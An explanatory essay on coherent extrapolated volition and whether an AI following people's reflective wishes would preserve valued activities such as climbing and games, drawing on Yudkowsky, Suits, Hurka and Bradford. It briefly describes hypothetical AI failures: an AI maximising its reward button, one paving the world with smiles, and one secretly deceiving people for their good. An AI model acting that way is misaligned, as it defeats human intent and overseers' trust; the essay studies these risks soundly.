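# Coherent extrapolated volition and the human activities people value for their own sake

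## Background: helping people who may not want the work done for them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a very powerful artificial intelligence in a 2004 paper of the same name. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be, so far as those wishes agree. The paper doesn't explain how to build such an AI, and nobody has built one.

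People climb, cook, garden, prove theorems and bring up children partly for the sake of doing these things. An old worry about very capable helpers is that an AI that could deliver every result on request might take away the reason for the activity. Whether an AI following CEV would do this depends on what people would want on reflection, and on whether that is definite enough to follow.

Mountaineering has a small version of the problem. In 2014 the Chinese climber Wang Jing took a helicopter past one of the most dangerous parts of the route up Mount Everest. Conrad Anker (2014), who had climbed Everest three times, suspected that some people who want more safety measures in mountaineering might side with her. He also recalled the British climber George Mallory, who in 1923 asked what use it was to climb Everest and answered that it was no use. Nirmal Purja, a Nepali climber with several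 Himalayan records, follows a stricter rule than Wang's. In remarks on the outdoor site GearJunkie, he said that he goes from base camp to the summit and back, and accepts a helicopter only in an emergency or when the summit no longer counts.

Suppose a helper with no practical limits met Purja at base camp. Purja wants to stand on the summit, but putting him there in a minute would be a bad way to help him. If he fell into a crevasse, leaving him there because he likes difficulty would be worse. Climbers disagree about help that falls between these extremes, such as weather forecasts, fixed ropes and bottled oxygen, and Wang might well accept what Purja would refuse. The helper can't tell which help to give from the goal alone, since both climbers have the same goal, and a rule against ever interfering would forbid the rescue.

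### Friendly AI and the need for a goal

Yudkowsky wrote the 2004 paper as part of a project called Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the project, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) specified that he meant AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and everything beyond that point. He thought such systems might quickly improve far past the human level, so he ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false. "Friendly" described what the system did and did not imply a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

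It was awkward to say which actions count as friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty answers. His own short version was the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and not as an instruction to a machine. He thought some of the disagreement was about facts. In his example, one party on a planet wants everyone to drive on the right and another wants everyone to drive on the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use it. But people can also be wrong about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky held that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, a standard that no list of instructions could meet.

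By 2004 Yudkowsky had split the work into three tasks: keeping an AI's goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework in which the goal did not wipe out humanity by accident. He thought the framework was the hardest. An AI rewarded when pleased users press a button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. One that had learned to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. CEV belongs to the second task, choosing something good to do. He thought this task was easier than designing the framework, but also that a project which failed at it would have achieved nothing, even if it solved everything else.

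The obvious method is to write down what matters. His objection to it uses a little notation. Let U(x) stand for how good an outcome x is by human lights, and suppose that it is a sum of separate components, one for each human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Programmers who give the AI ten principles have at best made rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten components. The AI then works to increase V₁ + … + V₁₀. It gets something wrong wherever a V differs from the U it copies. It gives no weight to components 11 to 245, so it will give up any amount of them for a small gain on the ten. Yudkowsky granted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, but he thought the problem remained, and that such an AI might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, as the robots do in the story "With Folded Hands".

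*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) twice includes self-reliance among the things people treasure, alongside love, laughter, fairness and naughtiness. A hurried list of human values would easily miss it. An AI instructed only to feed people, cure them and keep them safe would have no reason to leave them anything to do.

### Fred and the two boxes

The alternative was to have the AI work out from people themselves what they want, which required Yudkowsky to separate two senses of "want". In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's *decision*, because he asks for it, and box B is his *volition*, because it holds the diamond he wants.

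A helper who hands Fred box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky describes this failure in several ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box and would wish he had chosen box B, a choice he would never regret. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named box A only because of a guess. If he had known one simple fact, he would have asked for box B himself.

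Knowing all this, the helper could do any of six things:

- advise Fred to ask for box B instead;
- open the boxes and let him look inside;
- hand him box B;
- destroy box A with a flamethrower;
- quietly move the diamond from box B into box A;
- let Fred make his own mistake, so that he learns to choose more carefully.

The paper does not rank these ways of helping Fred, which differ in how much they leave to him. After advice or a look inside, he still chooses, and probably chooses better. If the helper hands him box B, he has the diamond without having chosen it, and if the helper uses the flamethrower, he has only one box to choose. Moving the diamond is the odd case, because Fred gets both what he asked for and what he wanted but goes on believing that he guesses well. If the helper lets him fail for the sake of his skill at choosing, he doesn't get the diamond.

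Small cases of the same kind come up every day. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, someone asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because they would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. Working out a wish in this way is called *extrapolating* a volition, and a person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding. In the lemonade and diamond cases, the inference is so simple that hardly anyone notices making it.

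Yudkowsky thought a human friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people guess badly at one another's wishes and are too fond of running one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky thought a machine with a genie's powers needed different precautions. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on Fred's orders would be not much different from a bullet.

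In the example, Fred wants only a diamond. In a variation, the boxes are the last stage of a treasure hunt he has been enjoying all afternoon. He still wants the diamond, and he would still pick box B if he knew the diamond was there, but he would be annoyed with a helper who told him. His volition now covers how he gets the diamond as well as whether he gets it. "What would Fred choose if he knew where it was?" is now a poor test, because not knowing is part of the fun. It would be better to ask what a well-informed Fred would want someone to do for the Fred who is still hunting.

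### Valued as a means, valued for its own sake

The treasure hunt depends on an old distinction between valuing something as a means, for what it leads to, and valuing it for its own sake, as an end and not only for the sake of something else. Philosophers call the second kind final value, the term that *A Distinction in Value* (1999) uses. One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why something is good, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Helping people in need is good because it gives them what they need, and that is good because it pleases them. Sooner or later the answer is that something just is good. The same entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that might be good in this way, which includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, activity, adventure and "power and experiences of achievement".

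Many writers use "intrinsic" to mean "valued for its own sake", but Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues for keeping the contrast between ends and means separate from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. For example, a climber can want her ascent as an end even though its value to her depends on something outside the experience, such as the fact that nobody carried her. "Valued" is also a weaker word than "valuable". Someone who thinks climbing is pointless can still accept that Purja values it for its own sake, because that is a fact about Purja.

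A person can value the same thing both for its own sake and for its results. In Plato's *Republic*, in the translation that Perseids hosts, Glaucon says people welcome understanding, sight and health "for both reasons". He puts harmless pleasures in a second group, which the commentary *A Fresh Start* explains as things people welcome just for the joy of having them. His third group is exercise, medical treatment and making money, which he thinks nobody would take on except for the rewards. Many runners would put exercise in a different group, so the sorting depends on whose wishes are in question.

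Someone may cook both to feed her family and because she likes cooking. A delivered meal would feed the family, but she wouldn't get to cook. A mathematician wants to know whether a theorem is true, and she could learn that from another person's proof, but she may also want to find the proof herself. Parents want their child to grow up healthy and kind and will accept a lot of help with that, but many also want to raise the child themselves, which no helper can do for them. A rough test is to ask whether the person would find anything missing if somebody else supplied an equally good result for free.

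Yudkowsky (2008), in *High Challenge*, compared curing cancer with running a race. In the first case, someone has worked on a cure for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers her a finished one for thirty dollars. She should take it, he wrote, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun in the research. In a race, it matters that the runner uses her own skill and willpower rather than pressing a button marked "Win". The result matters in both cases, since a runner with no interest in winning is hardly racing, but only the cure is still worth having when someone else provides it.

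### The argument in four premises

On the face of it, an AI that followed people's extrapolated volitions (or, more plainly, their "reflective wishes") should treat the cure and the race differently. The argument for expecting this has four premises.

1. People value some activities for their own sake.
2. They would go on valuing them in this way after reflection, with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding.
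3. People's reflective wishes are definite enough, and agree enough, to guide an AI.
4. An AI can act on those wishes without improper interference in people's lives.

Therefore, an AI guided by people's reflective wishes would preserve those activities.

In this argument, preserving an activity means leaving people able to do it and keeping what makes it worth doing. An AI could give a finished proof to anyone who asked for one and still preserve mathematics, as long as people who want to find proofs could still do so and still care about it. The argument does not call for making people do an activity, such as climbing mountains.

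The premise about reflection addresses cases like Fred's. He stops wanting box A as soon as he learns where the diamond is, and people might likewise stop liking effort if they liked it only because they believed it was unavoidable. The premise is that, for at least some activities, the liking would survive. Definiteness and agreement are separate requirements. One person's wishes might depend on which arguments she heard first, and two people with definite wishes might still want incompatible things. Interference concerns how the AI acts once it knows what people want. If it secretly arranged for every climber to succeed, it would resemble the helper who moves the diamond, and it would spoil the climb while granting the wish.

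Yudkowsky's guess in 2004 was close to the conclusion. He thought people would want a CEV that gave civilisation "emergency first aid" and did not "do humanity's work on our behalf". He also discouraged others from guessing. On the mailing list where he and his readers discussed the idea, anyone who wanted to argue about what CEV would produce first had to donate ten dollars to the Singularity Institute for every 48 hours of argument.

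## How coherent extrapolated volition is meant to work

Yudkowsky defined CEV in one long sentence, "in poetic terms", and then explained it clause by clause. Some clauses describe changes to the people whose wishes the AI is working out. The others specify which of the resulting wishes the AI should act on.

Putting the sentence into practice requires a procedure, which Yudkowsky called a *dynamic*. The AI starts with a model of someone's mind, perhaps a complete readout of their brain, and adds whatever else it knows, such as which box holds Fred's diamond. It then judges what that person would want. In principle, it is predicting the result of an experiment in which the person gains new knowledge, sits and thinks for a year, grows up for another fifty years, and is then asked what they want. Yudkowsky wanted this to be a question of simple fact, so that skill at prediction would be enough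 to answer it. He did not say how to program the procedure, and he warned that someone could give the same name to a program that ignored the person's mind entirely.

### Changes to the person

The clause "knew more" corrects mistakes about facts, which is how Fred gets his diamond. It can also affect activities that people enjoy. Suppose a woman bakes bread every morning because she thinks shop bread makes her ill. If she learned that it didn't, she might stop baking, or she might carry on because she had come to like it, and the AI has to predict which she would do.

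"Thought faster" covers what people could work out from what they already know. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking better as well as longer, as a person might with more neurons. In his example, a man plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, he would find and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. The example assumes that he wants only the banana. If he also enjoys building things out of ropes and sticks, another week of thought might lead him to an even more elaborate plan.

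The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" deals with wishes that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, even though it is Fred's decision. He calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane".

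A less violent case is someone who watches television every evening and wishes she were the kind of person who practised the cello. An AI that followed only her decisions would give her more television. One that followed her volition would also count her wish about herself, if she would still have it once she knew how much practice the cello takes. It isn't obvious that this wish should always override her decisions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the proposal, leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the others.

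"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should imagine people maturing in one another's company rather than each alone. People change one another's minds, so an AI that ignored this would predict them badly. Yudkowsky also hoped that growing up together would make people nicer. The AI could still leave out influences that people would not think worth having, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television show. He thought that nobody could predict social life in detail, but that one person's wishes were no easier to predict. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on the chapter about CEV in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, the philosopher took the clause to mean that people would do their learning and self-improvement with adequate social contact.

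### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities for describing how trustworthy such predictions are. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is the unpredictability of the result when someone's wishes are extrapolated. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and whether you do depends on things the AI cannot know or compute, your volition has spread. Wanting to be a better person can increase spread, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become has left thousands of later choices open. Wanting to be better can also reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagined someone who couldn't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

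*Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another. Your wishes are muddled if you would not want a banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. An AI might predict both reactions perfectly and still have no way to please you.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky marked four points on the scale:

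- at ground zero is the person's actual decision;
- at a short distance are wishes that they would readily agree with after an explanation;
- at a medium distance are wishes that would take long education and argument, and would then seem obvious in hindsight;
- at a long distance are wishes that they would find blankly incomprehensible, which is different from finding them annoying or outrageous.

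Fred's wish for box B is a short distance from his decision, and his wish not to kill Steve is a medium distance away. In a harder case, Yudkowsky made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asked what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He might write quite different programs depending on how those years went, and the Fred of today might not recognise any of the people he could become. But some of his current wishes already apply, and he is much clearer about not wanting a particular disaster than about which design he would want. Even without knowing what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

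### Agreement and influence

Humanity as a whole has spread too. Some of its possible futures depend on decisions people have not yet made, and in those cases the AI should keep the options open and wait. The clause about acting where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" covers this. Yudkowsky explained on the wiki of the forum LessWrong that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of people's extrapolated wishes. The word is commonly misread as a claim that those wishes are bound to be coherent.

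The next clause concerns wishes that "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, on a matter where those volitions have little muddle or spread and nobody strongly disagrees. Coherence increases as more people agree, feel more strongly, or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. This differs from a majority vote in that, as he wrote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

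The paper has no formula for this, but a toy calculation illustrates how it could happen. Suppose that 60% of people would mildly like to do away with home kitchens, although they also complain whenever they can't cook. Another 10% very much want to keep them. Give each group a weight equal to its share of humanity, times the strength of its wish, times the clarity of its wish, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1:

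weight of the 60% = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06

weight of the 10% = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.09

The smaller group has more weight, so the kitchens stay. If the larger group sorted out its contradictions, its clarity would rise to 1.0 and its weight to 0.12, which is more than the smaller group's 0.09. A change in how clearly people think can therefore reverse the result without anyone changing sides. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them is one of many ways to combine them.

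Yudkowsky used the word *influence* for whatever the AI does in the service of wishes that cohere. He thought the AI should need little agreement to rule out a narrow range of possible futures, but a lot to steer humanity into such a range. If there are a thousand possible futures and the AI wrongly rules out one, people still have 999 to choose from, but if it wrongly picks one, they lose the other 999. Preventing every future but one is the same as choosing that one, so the agreement needed depends on how many futures the AI would rule out, not on whether its instruction is worded as a prohibition.

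As distance, muddle and spread increase, an instruction to do something should also lose force faster than a warning does. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive can understand. This is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now.

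The same caution would help protect activities that people value for their own sake. Under these rules, an AI would need fairly little agreement to refuse to wipe out cooking or climbing, but a great deal to make anyone cook or climb. It would also be slow to abolish an activity just because extrapolated versions of people, changed too much for us to understand, had lost interest in it.

### The initial dynamic

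The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI determines which of Fred's desires he would want it to take into account before it determines what he wants. A gambler, for example, might want his urge to gamble left out of the calculation. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" means that the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

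Yudkowsky tried to avoid circularity by extrapolating in steps. Asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser is circular, because the question already needs a definition of wisdom. You can instead ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. A version of you that is wiser by that definition can then choose a second one, and so on until the answers stop changing. The extrapolation has to start from you as you are now, and the AI has to keep track of how far each step moves from that starting point.

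The programmers write a procedure that Yudkowsky called the *initial dynamic*. It only has to be good enough to answer a very complicated question, namely what procedure people would want in its place. The answer might be a better way to extrapolate wishes, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. If people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated volitions, the system should replace itself with something else they want or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky compared writing the initial dynamic to building an AI just clever enough to improve its own code.

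Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this before he published the paper. Within two days of writing it, he added to the text that "This essay is already obsolete!" He had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a system that people would be happy to live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". The rules about coherence and influence suited the second purpose better, so he moved them out of the initial dynamic unless they could do no harm there. If every change needed wide agreement, replacing the programmers' first attempt would need it too, and might never happen.

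As a result, the protections for cooks and climbers are weak, because they are only Yudkowsky's guess about what people would choose to live under. A sufficiently strong majority of extrapolated volitions could choose something else, including a system in which a determined 10% can't block anything. Yudkowsky accepted this because he did not trust himself to set permanent rules.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejected starting with a procedure that served each person's volition separately. He thought this might be a good eventual arrangement but a bad initial one. People who start with a shared procedure can agree to switch to separate ones, but people who start with separate ones have no shared procedure for switching back. The programmers would also have to decide correctly, once and for all, who counts as an individual. He gave the example of a six-month-old baby, whose own mind contains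 no idea that it should grow into an ordinary adult. That idea comes from its parents and its genes.

In both versions the AI starts from the wishes of everyone now alive. Arbital explains that a wider group is unnecessary, because if people would decide on reflection to give weight to animals or the dead, the AI would do so anyway. If the programmers included animals from the start, they might lock in a mistake. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people who disagree about much else might accept.

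Yudkowsky wrote that people's ordinary decisions, even whims, still carry some weight, although a prediction that the person would later be horrified may outweigh them. He expected decisions and volitions to converge as people learned more. Eventually a direct vote could settle what humanity wants, and the AI would no longer need to guess. He meant CEV to be temporary and to give people time to grow up.

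### Failing visibly, and the Last Judge

If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, depending on the case, rather than guess. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt would have to "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky thought that forcing an AI to give a confident answer when its method had broken down was one of the worst mistakes a designer could make.

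Extremely detailed predictions might require simulating people so accurately that the simulations were themselves people, which would be an ethical problem. Yudkowsky thought that a coarser model could be enough to choose the next procedure. Such a model might give a 99% probability that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposal, even if the AI could not predict what any one person would say.

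After a failure, the programmers could try another reasonable definition of what people want, but Yudkowsky suggested limiting them to about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Even after one failure, he wanted them to rethink their whole strategy before trying again. Arbital adds that if an answer passed only after a dozen attempts, it would probably just be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

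The procedure might also run smoothly and produce something terrible. To guard against this, Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, one broad-minded person who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not edit it. He argued that programmers who could adjust the outcome until they liked it would in effect be ruling the world, but that anyone may refuse to finish a project. He left open whether the design needed a Last Judge, pending further theory.

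The Judge's job would be hard to do well. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thought interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and might have made them wonder whether ending slavery was a mistake. A good future would likewise contain something that shocks people today, so horror alone can't justify rejecting one. A Judge who saw a world without mountaineers would have to work out whether people had lost something they cared about or had found something they liked better.

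A programming error could destroy everyone if nobody looks at the simulated future, but programmers who look may be tempted to override a result merely because it surprises them. Arbital suggests reducing this temptation by letting no other information out when the Judge says no, for example by putting the Judge in a room with explosives that go off at that answer. According to the same page, even looking could be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain things that take control of the viewer's mind.

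### People's minds instead of a list of principles

Yudkowsky had several objections to the seemingly simpler option of having programmers write down some good principles. One, discussed earlier, is that a short list leaves out most of what people care about.

Moral principles are written for human readers. Someone who tells a student to be fair doesn't have to explain what fairness is for, because they can rely on emotions they both share. An AI doesn't have that background unless somebody builds it in. Yudkowsky thought that people who proposed ten commandments for an AI were imagining an attentive human student.

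The people who write the list may also be wrong, and if the list is fixed, nobody could correct their mistakes later. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky suspected that something normal today would later seem just as bad. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and "buying mass-manufactured tools". The last example shows that he did not assume people would always want more done for them.

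Getting people to agree on a list is also a problem. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were writing an AI and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. Neither side could usefully tell the other to adopt its values, but he thought each could advise the other to look past its present opinions and include everyone. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron, one saying 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program his number into an AI, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy nobody, but they could agree on an AI that weighs the evidence. The comparison works best before the AI has produced an answer, and it assumes that the moral question, like the question of the electron's mass, has an answer both sides would accept.

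Pointing the AI at people's minds also means that nobody has to list in advance everything people value. An AI following CEV would learn about fun and self-reliance from the people who treasure them. If people would stop caring about self-reliance after reflection, the AI would stop protecting it, whereas a list could have protected it regardless. Yudkowsky made a similar point to a reader who wanted certain rights guaranteed from the start. He guessed that people would add a bill of rights at the next stage, but said that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

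*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, agrees with the reader in that exchange. It describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish could override, arguing that almost any goal needs these to succeed. Above that floor, it leaves room for different values. It says CEV already needs accuracy and competence to predict what people would want, so the floor adds only honesty and predictable rules.

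Such a floor would stop a helper from secretly moving Fred's diamond, or an AI from secretly arranging a climber's success. It also avoids part of Yudkowsky's case against lists, because a list of limits can be useful with only a few items, whereas a list of goals has to be complete or the AI may sacrifice whatever is missing. But the floor would do little for self-reliance, because an honest, competent and predictable AI could still openly do everything for everyone.

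### Later versions of the proposal

Arbital words the central question a little differently from the 2004 paper. The AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. It still acts only so far as most of them would predictably want the same things. This version leaves out the clause about growing up together, and the omission might matter for activities such as bringing up children or playing in a band, where people learn what they like from one another.

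The restatement is also much clearer about when to try CEV. CEV is for a second AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. The first should be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job. CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission of its own, which is harder to make safe. The goal also refers to itself, and phrases such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgements. Before an AI could follow CEV, it might have to learn what people mean by their instructions, and before that it would need some way to learn goals at all. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would get this right the first time. In 2023, after the researcher Thomas Cederborg had found a serious flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, Yudkowsky added a note saying that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans to attempt at their present level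 of intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate.

Other writers now tend to treat CEV as a forerunner of their own proposals. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls it an early version of what Bostrom named "indirect normativity", in which an AI works out what is good instead of being told. The paper is about helping people flourish while many people and organisations build and use AI, and it does not assume that their ideas of flourishing lead to one coherent endpoint.

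Yudkowsky has not abandoned the idea. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe CEV as "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should follow. They say they like it but that it may be the wrong approach. For now they consider the subject a distraction, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal and they want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. If CEV is ever used, they want the AI to solve enough of the problems in human life that the result is unlikely to be catastrophically bad, but they do not expect it to solve all of them.

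## Effort and achievement

A climber may want exercise, a view and a story to tell afterwards, and a sufficiently capable helper could give her all of these without the risk of injury. If she wanted nothing else, the difficulty of the climb would only be a drawback, and the helper would do her a favour by removing it. The climb itself matters to her only if she also wants something the helper can't give her, and the most obvious possibility is the difficulty.

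### Obstacles people choose

People who play games make things harder for themselves on purpose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing. Hurka's half of the paper starts from Suits's definition.

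According to Suits, every game has a goal that someone could describe, and reach, without playing. In golf the goal is to get a ball into a hole, and in mountaineering it is to stand on top of a mountain. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway, and a climber may not charter a helicopter. The player must also accept these rules willingly, because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also works inefficiently, but he isn't playing, since he would rather have the machine.

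On this account, Wang and Purja had the same goal on Everest but accepted different rules.

A player can accept the rules of a game without wanting the difficulty they create. Hurka imagines a golfer who plays purely for money and obeys the rules because he has to play golf to get paid. An amateur accepts the rules at least partly because they make golf hard. Only the amateur values the activity for its own sake, though Hurka thinks most players share the amateur's attitude to some degree.

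Suits went on to ask what people would do in a utopia. In *Sports in Utopia*'s retelling in Ploughshares, docile robots meet every material need, and people have nothing left to do but play games. Carpentry becomes a game too. One of Suits's characters could order a house by telepathy but decides to build it because building takes more skill. He still wants the house, but he follows a rule against telepathy for the sake of the work.

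Suits concluded that playing games was the supreme good. Hurka finds the argument unpersuasive and thinks many other states and activities are just as valuable. The example shows that carpentry could survive even if something made houses on request, but not that many people would choose it over lying in the sun.

### What difficulty adds

Hurka thinks difficult activities are good in themselves. One of his two reasons comes from what we call an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. He thinks the best explanation is that achievements are difficult and greater ones are usually more difficult.

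His other reason compares achievement with knowledge. Knowing a law that explains many facts is better than knowing the same number of unrelated facts, such as how many grains of sand there are on each of seven beaches. Likewise, reaching a goal by way of many smaller goals is better than reaching the same number of unrelated ones. Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way of counting this. Each goal reached scores one unit, plus one more for every other goal that served as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches a summit by setting up a high camp and finding a safe route, and does each of those by way of two smaller tasks:

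four smaller tasks: 4 × 1 = 4

camp and route: 2 × (1 + 2) = 6

summit: 1 + 6 = 7

The climb scores 17 in total, while seven unconnected successes would score 7. A helicopter passenger who reaches the same summit in one step scores 1. Longer chains of means and ends raise the score, and they also make the climb harder, because more can go wrong and keeping track of them takes more skill.

The model measures complexity rather than strain. Hurka admits that it doesn't cover brute strength, and he is unsure why people admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests. He also thinks that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. An amateur climber therefore gains from doing something difficult and again from doing it because it is difficult.

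The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives strain a larger role in achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) summarises the theory from her book *Achievement* (2015), which holds that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. She defines difficulty in terms of effort. The product can be worthless in itself, as standing on a mountain is. Someone who struggles towards a goal with no real understanding of what he is doing does not meet the competence requirement, but a competent process can involve luck, as the discovery of penicillin did.

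To explain why effort would be good, Bradford turns to *perfectionism*, the theory that a good human life consists in using characteristically human capacities well. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity, and Bradford adds the will, which people use heavily when they do something hard. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) recounts a thought experiment from her book in which Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the ordinary ups and downs of a writer. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more, and since the novels are equally good, she attributes the difference to the difficulty.

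### A heap of sand and a button

Suppose a man spends a day moving 1,000 grains of sand across a table with tweezers. The task tries his patience, he does it competently, and it benefits nobody. On Bradford's theory, this seems to be an achievement with some value. She accepts a similar result about doing laundry with a washboard, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better. She argues that hobbies show what people think is worth doing for its own sake, and that many popular hobbies are difficult. There is still good reason not to take up washing clothes this way, because other people need our time and there are more valuable achievements to pursue.

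That second reply would be somewhat weaker in a world where AI had dealt with the urgent jobs. The better achievements would still be available, so the man with the tweezers would still have reason to take up the violin instead. But if he had already practised the violin and had a free afternoon, Bradford's theory would give him some reason to move the sand.

Hurka's counting method does worse at first. Each of the 1,000 grains scores 1, and moving the heap scores 1 + 1,000, for a total of 2,001, far more than the climb. He amends the method by denying significant value to achievements whose smaller goals are all repetitions of one kind, which gives the expected answer about the sand. The amendment also suggests that we admire hard activities for their variety and skill, and that difficulty often accompanies these.

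An AI following people's reflective wishes would have to predict whether a man who moves sand with tweezers would still want to do it if he understood himself better. It wouldn't have to settle whether the activity is valuable. If he would still want to, the AI has a reason to let him continue. Otherwise, it has no reason to equip anyone for the task.

Suppose that pressing a button would cure a fatal disease. Pressing it takes no effort, so for Bradford it is no achievement, and Hurka's method gives it the minimum score. Both can still consider pressing it important, because the cure is worth having however it is obtained. Yudkowsky's researcher should take the alien's cancer cure for the same reason.

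Hurka thinks a hard activity is better in itself when it produces something good, so he thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In a push-button utopia, people could practice medicine as a game, but it would lack this added value because they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka accepts this loss and still thinks such a world might be better on balance than any world that needs doctors. A helper probably could not prevent the loss without leaving people ill for others to treat.

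### Difficulty worth removing

Hirji objects to measuring the value of an achievement by the effort it took. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England with equal talent for poetry. William gets schooling, freedom and time, and writes classics. Judith does housework, marries against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper when she can. If Judith has the harder time, a theory based on effort implies that her achievement has greater essential value than William's, and greater essential value than it would have had if she had faced fewer obstacles and written better poems.

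Bradford could answer that Judith's persistence is impressive and that William's poems have other kinds of value. Hirji agrees about the persistence but argues that the two struggle with different things. William's effort goes into drafting and revising, which are part of writing poetry. Much of Judith's goes into finding a free hour and convincing herself that she is allowed to write, and these struggles keep her from becoming the poet she could have been.

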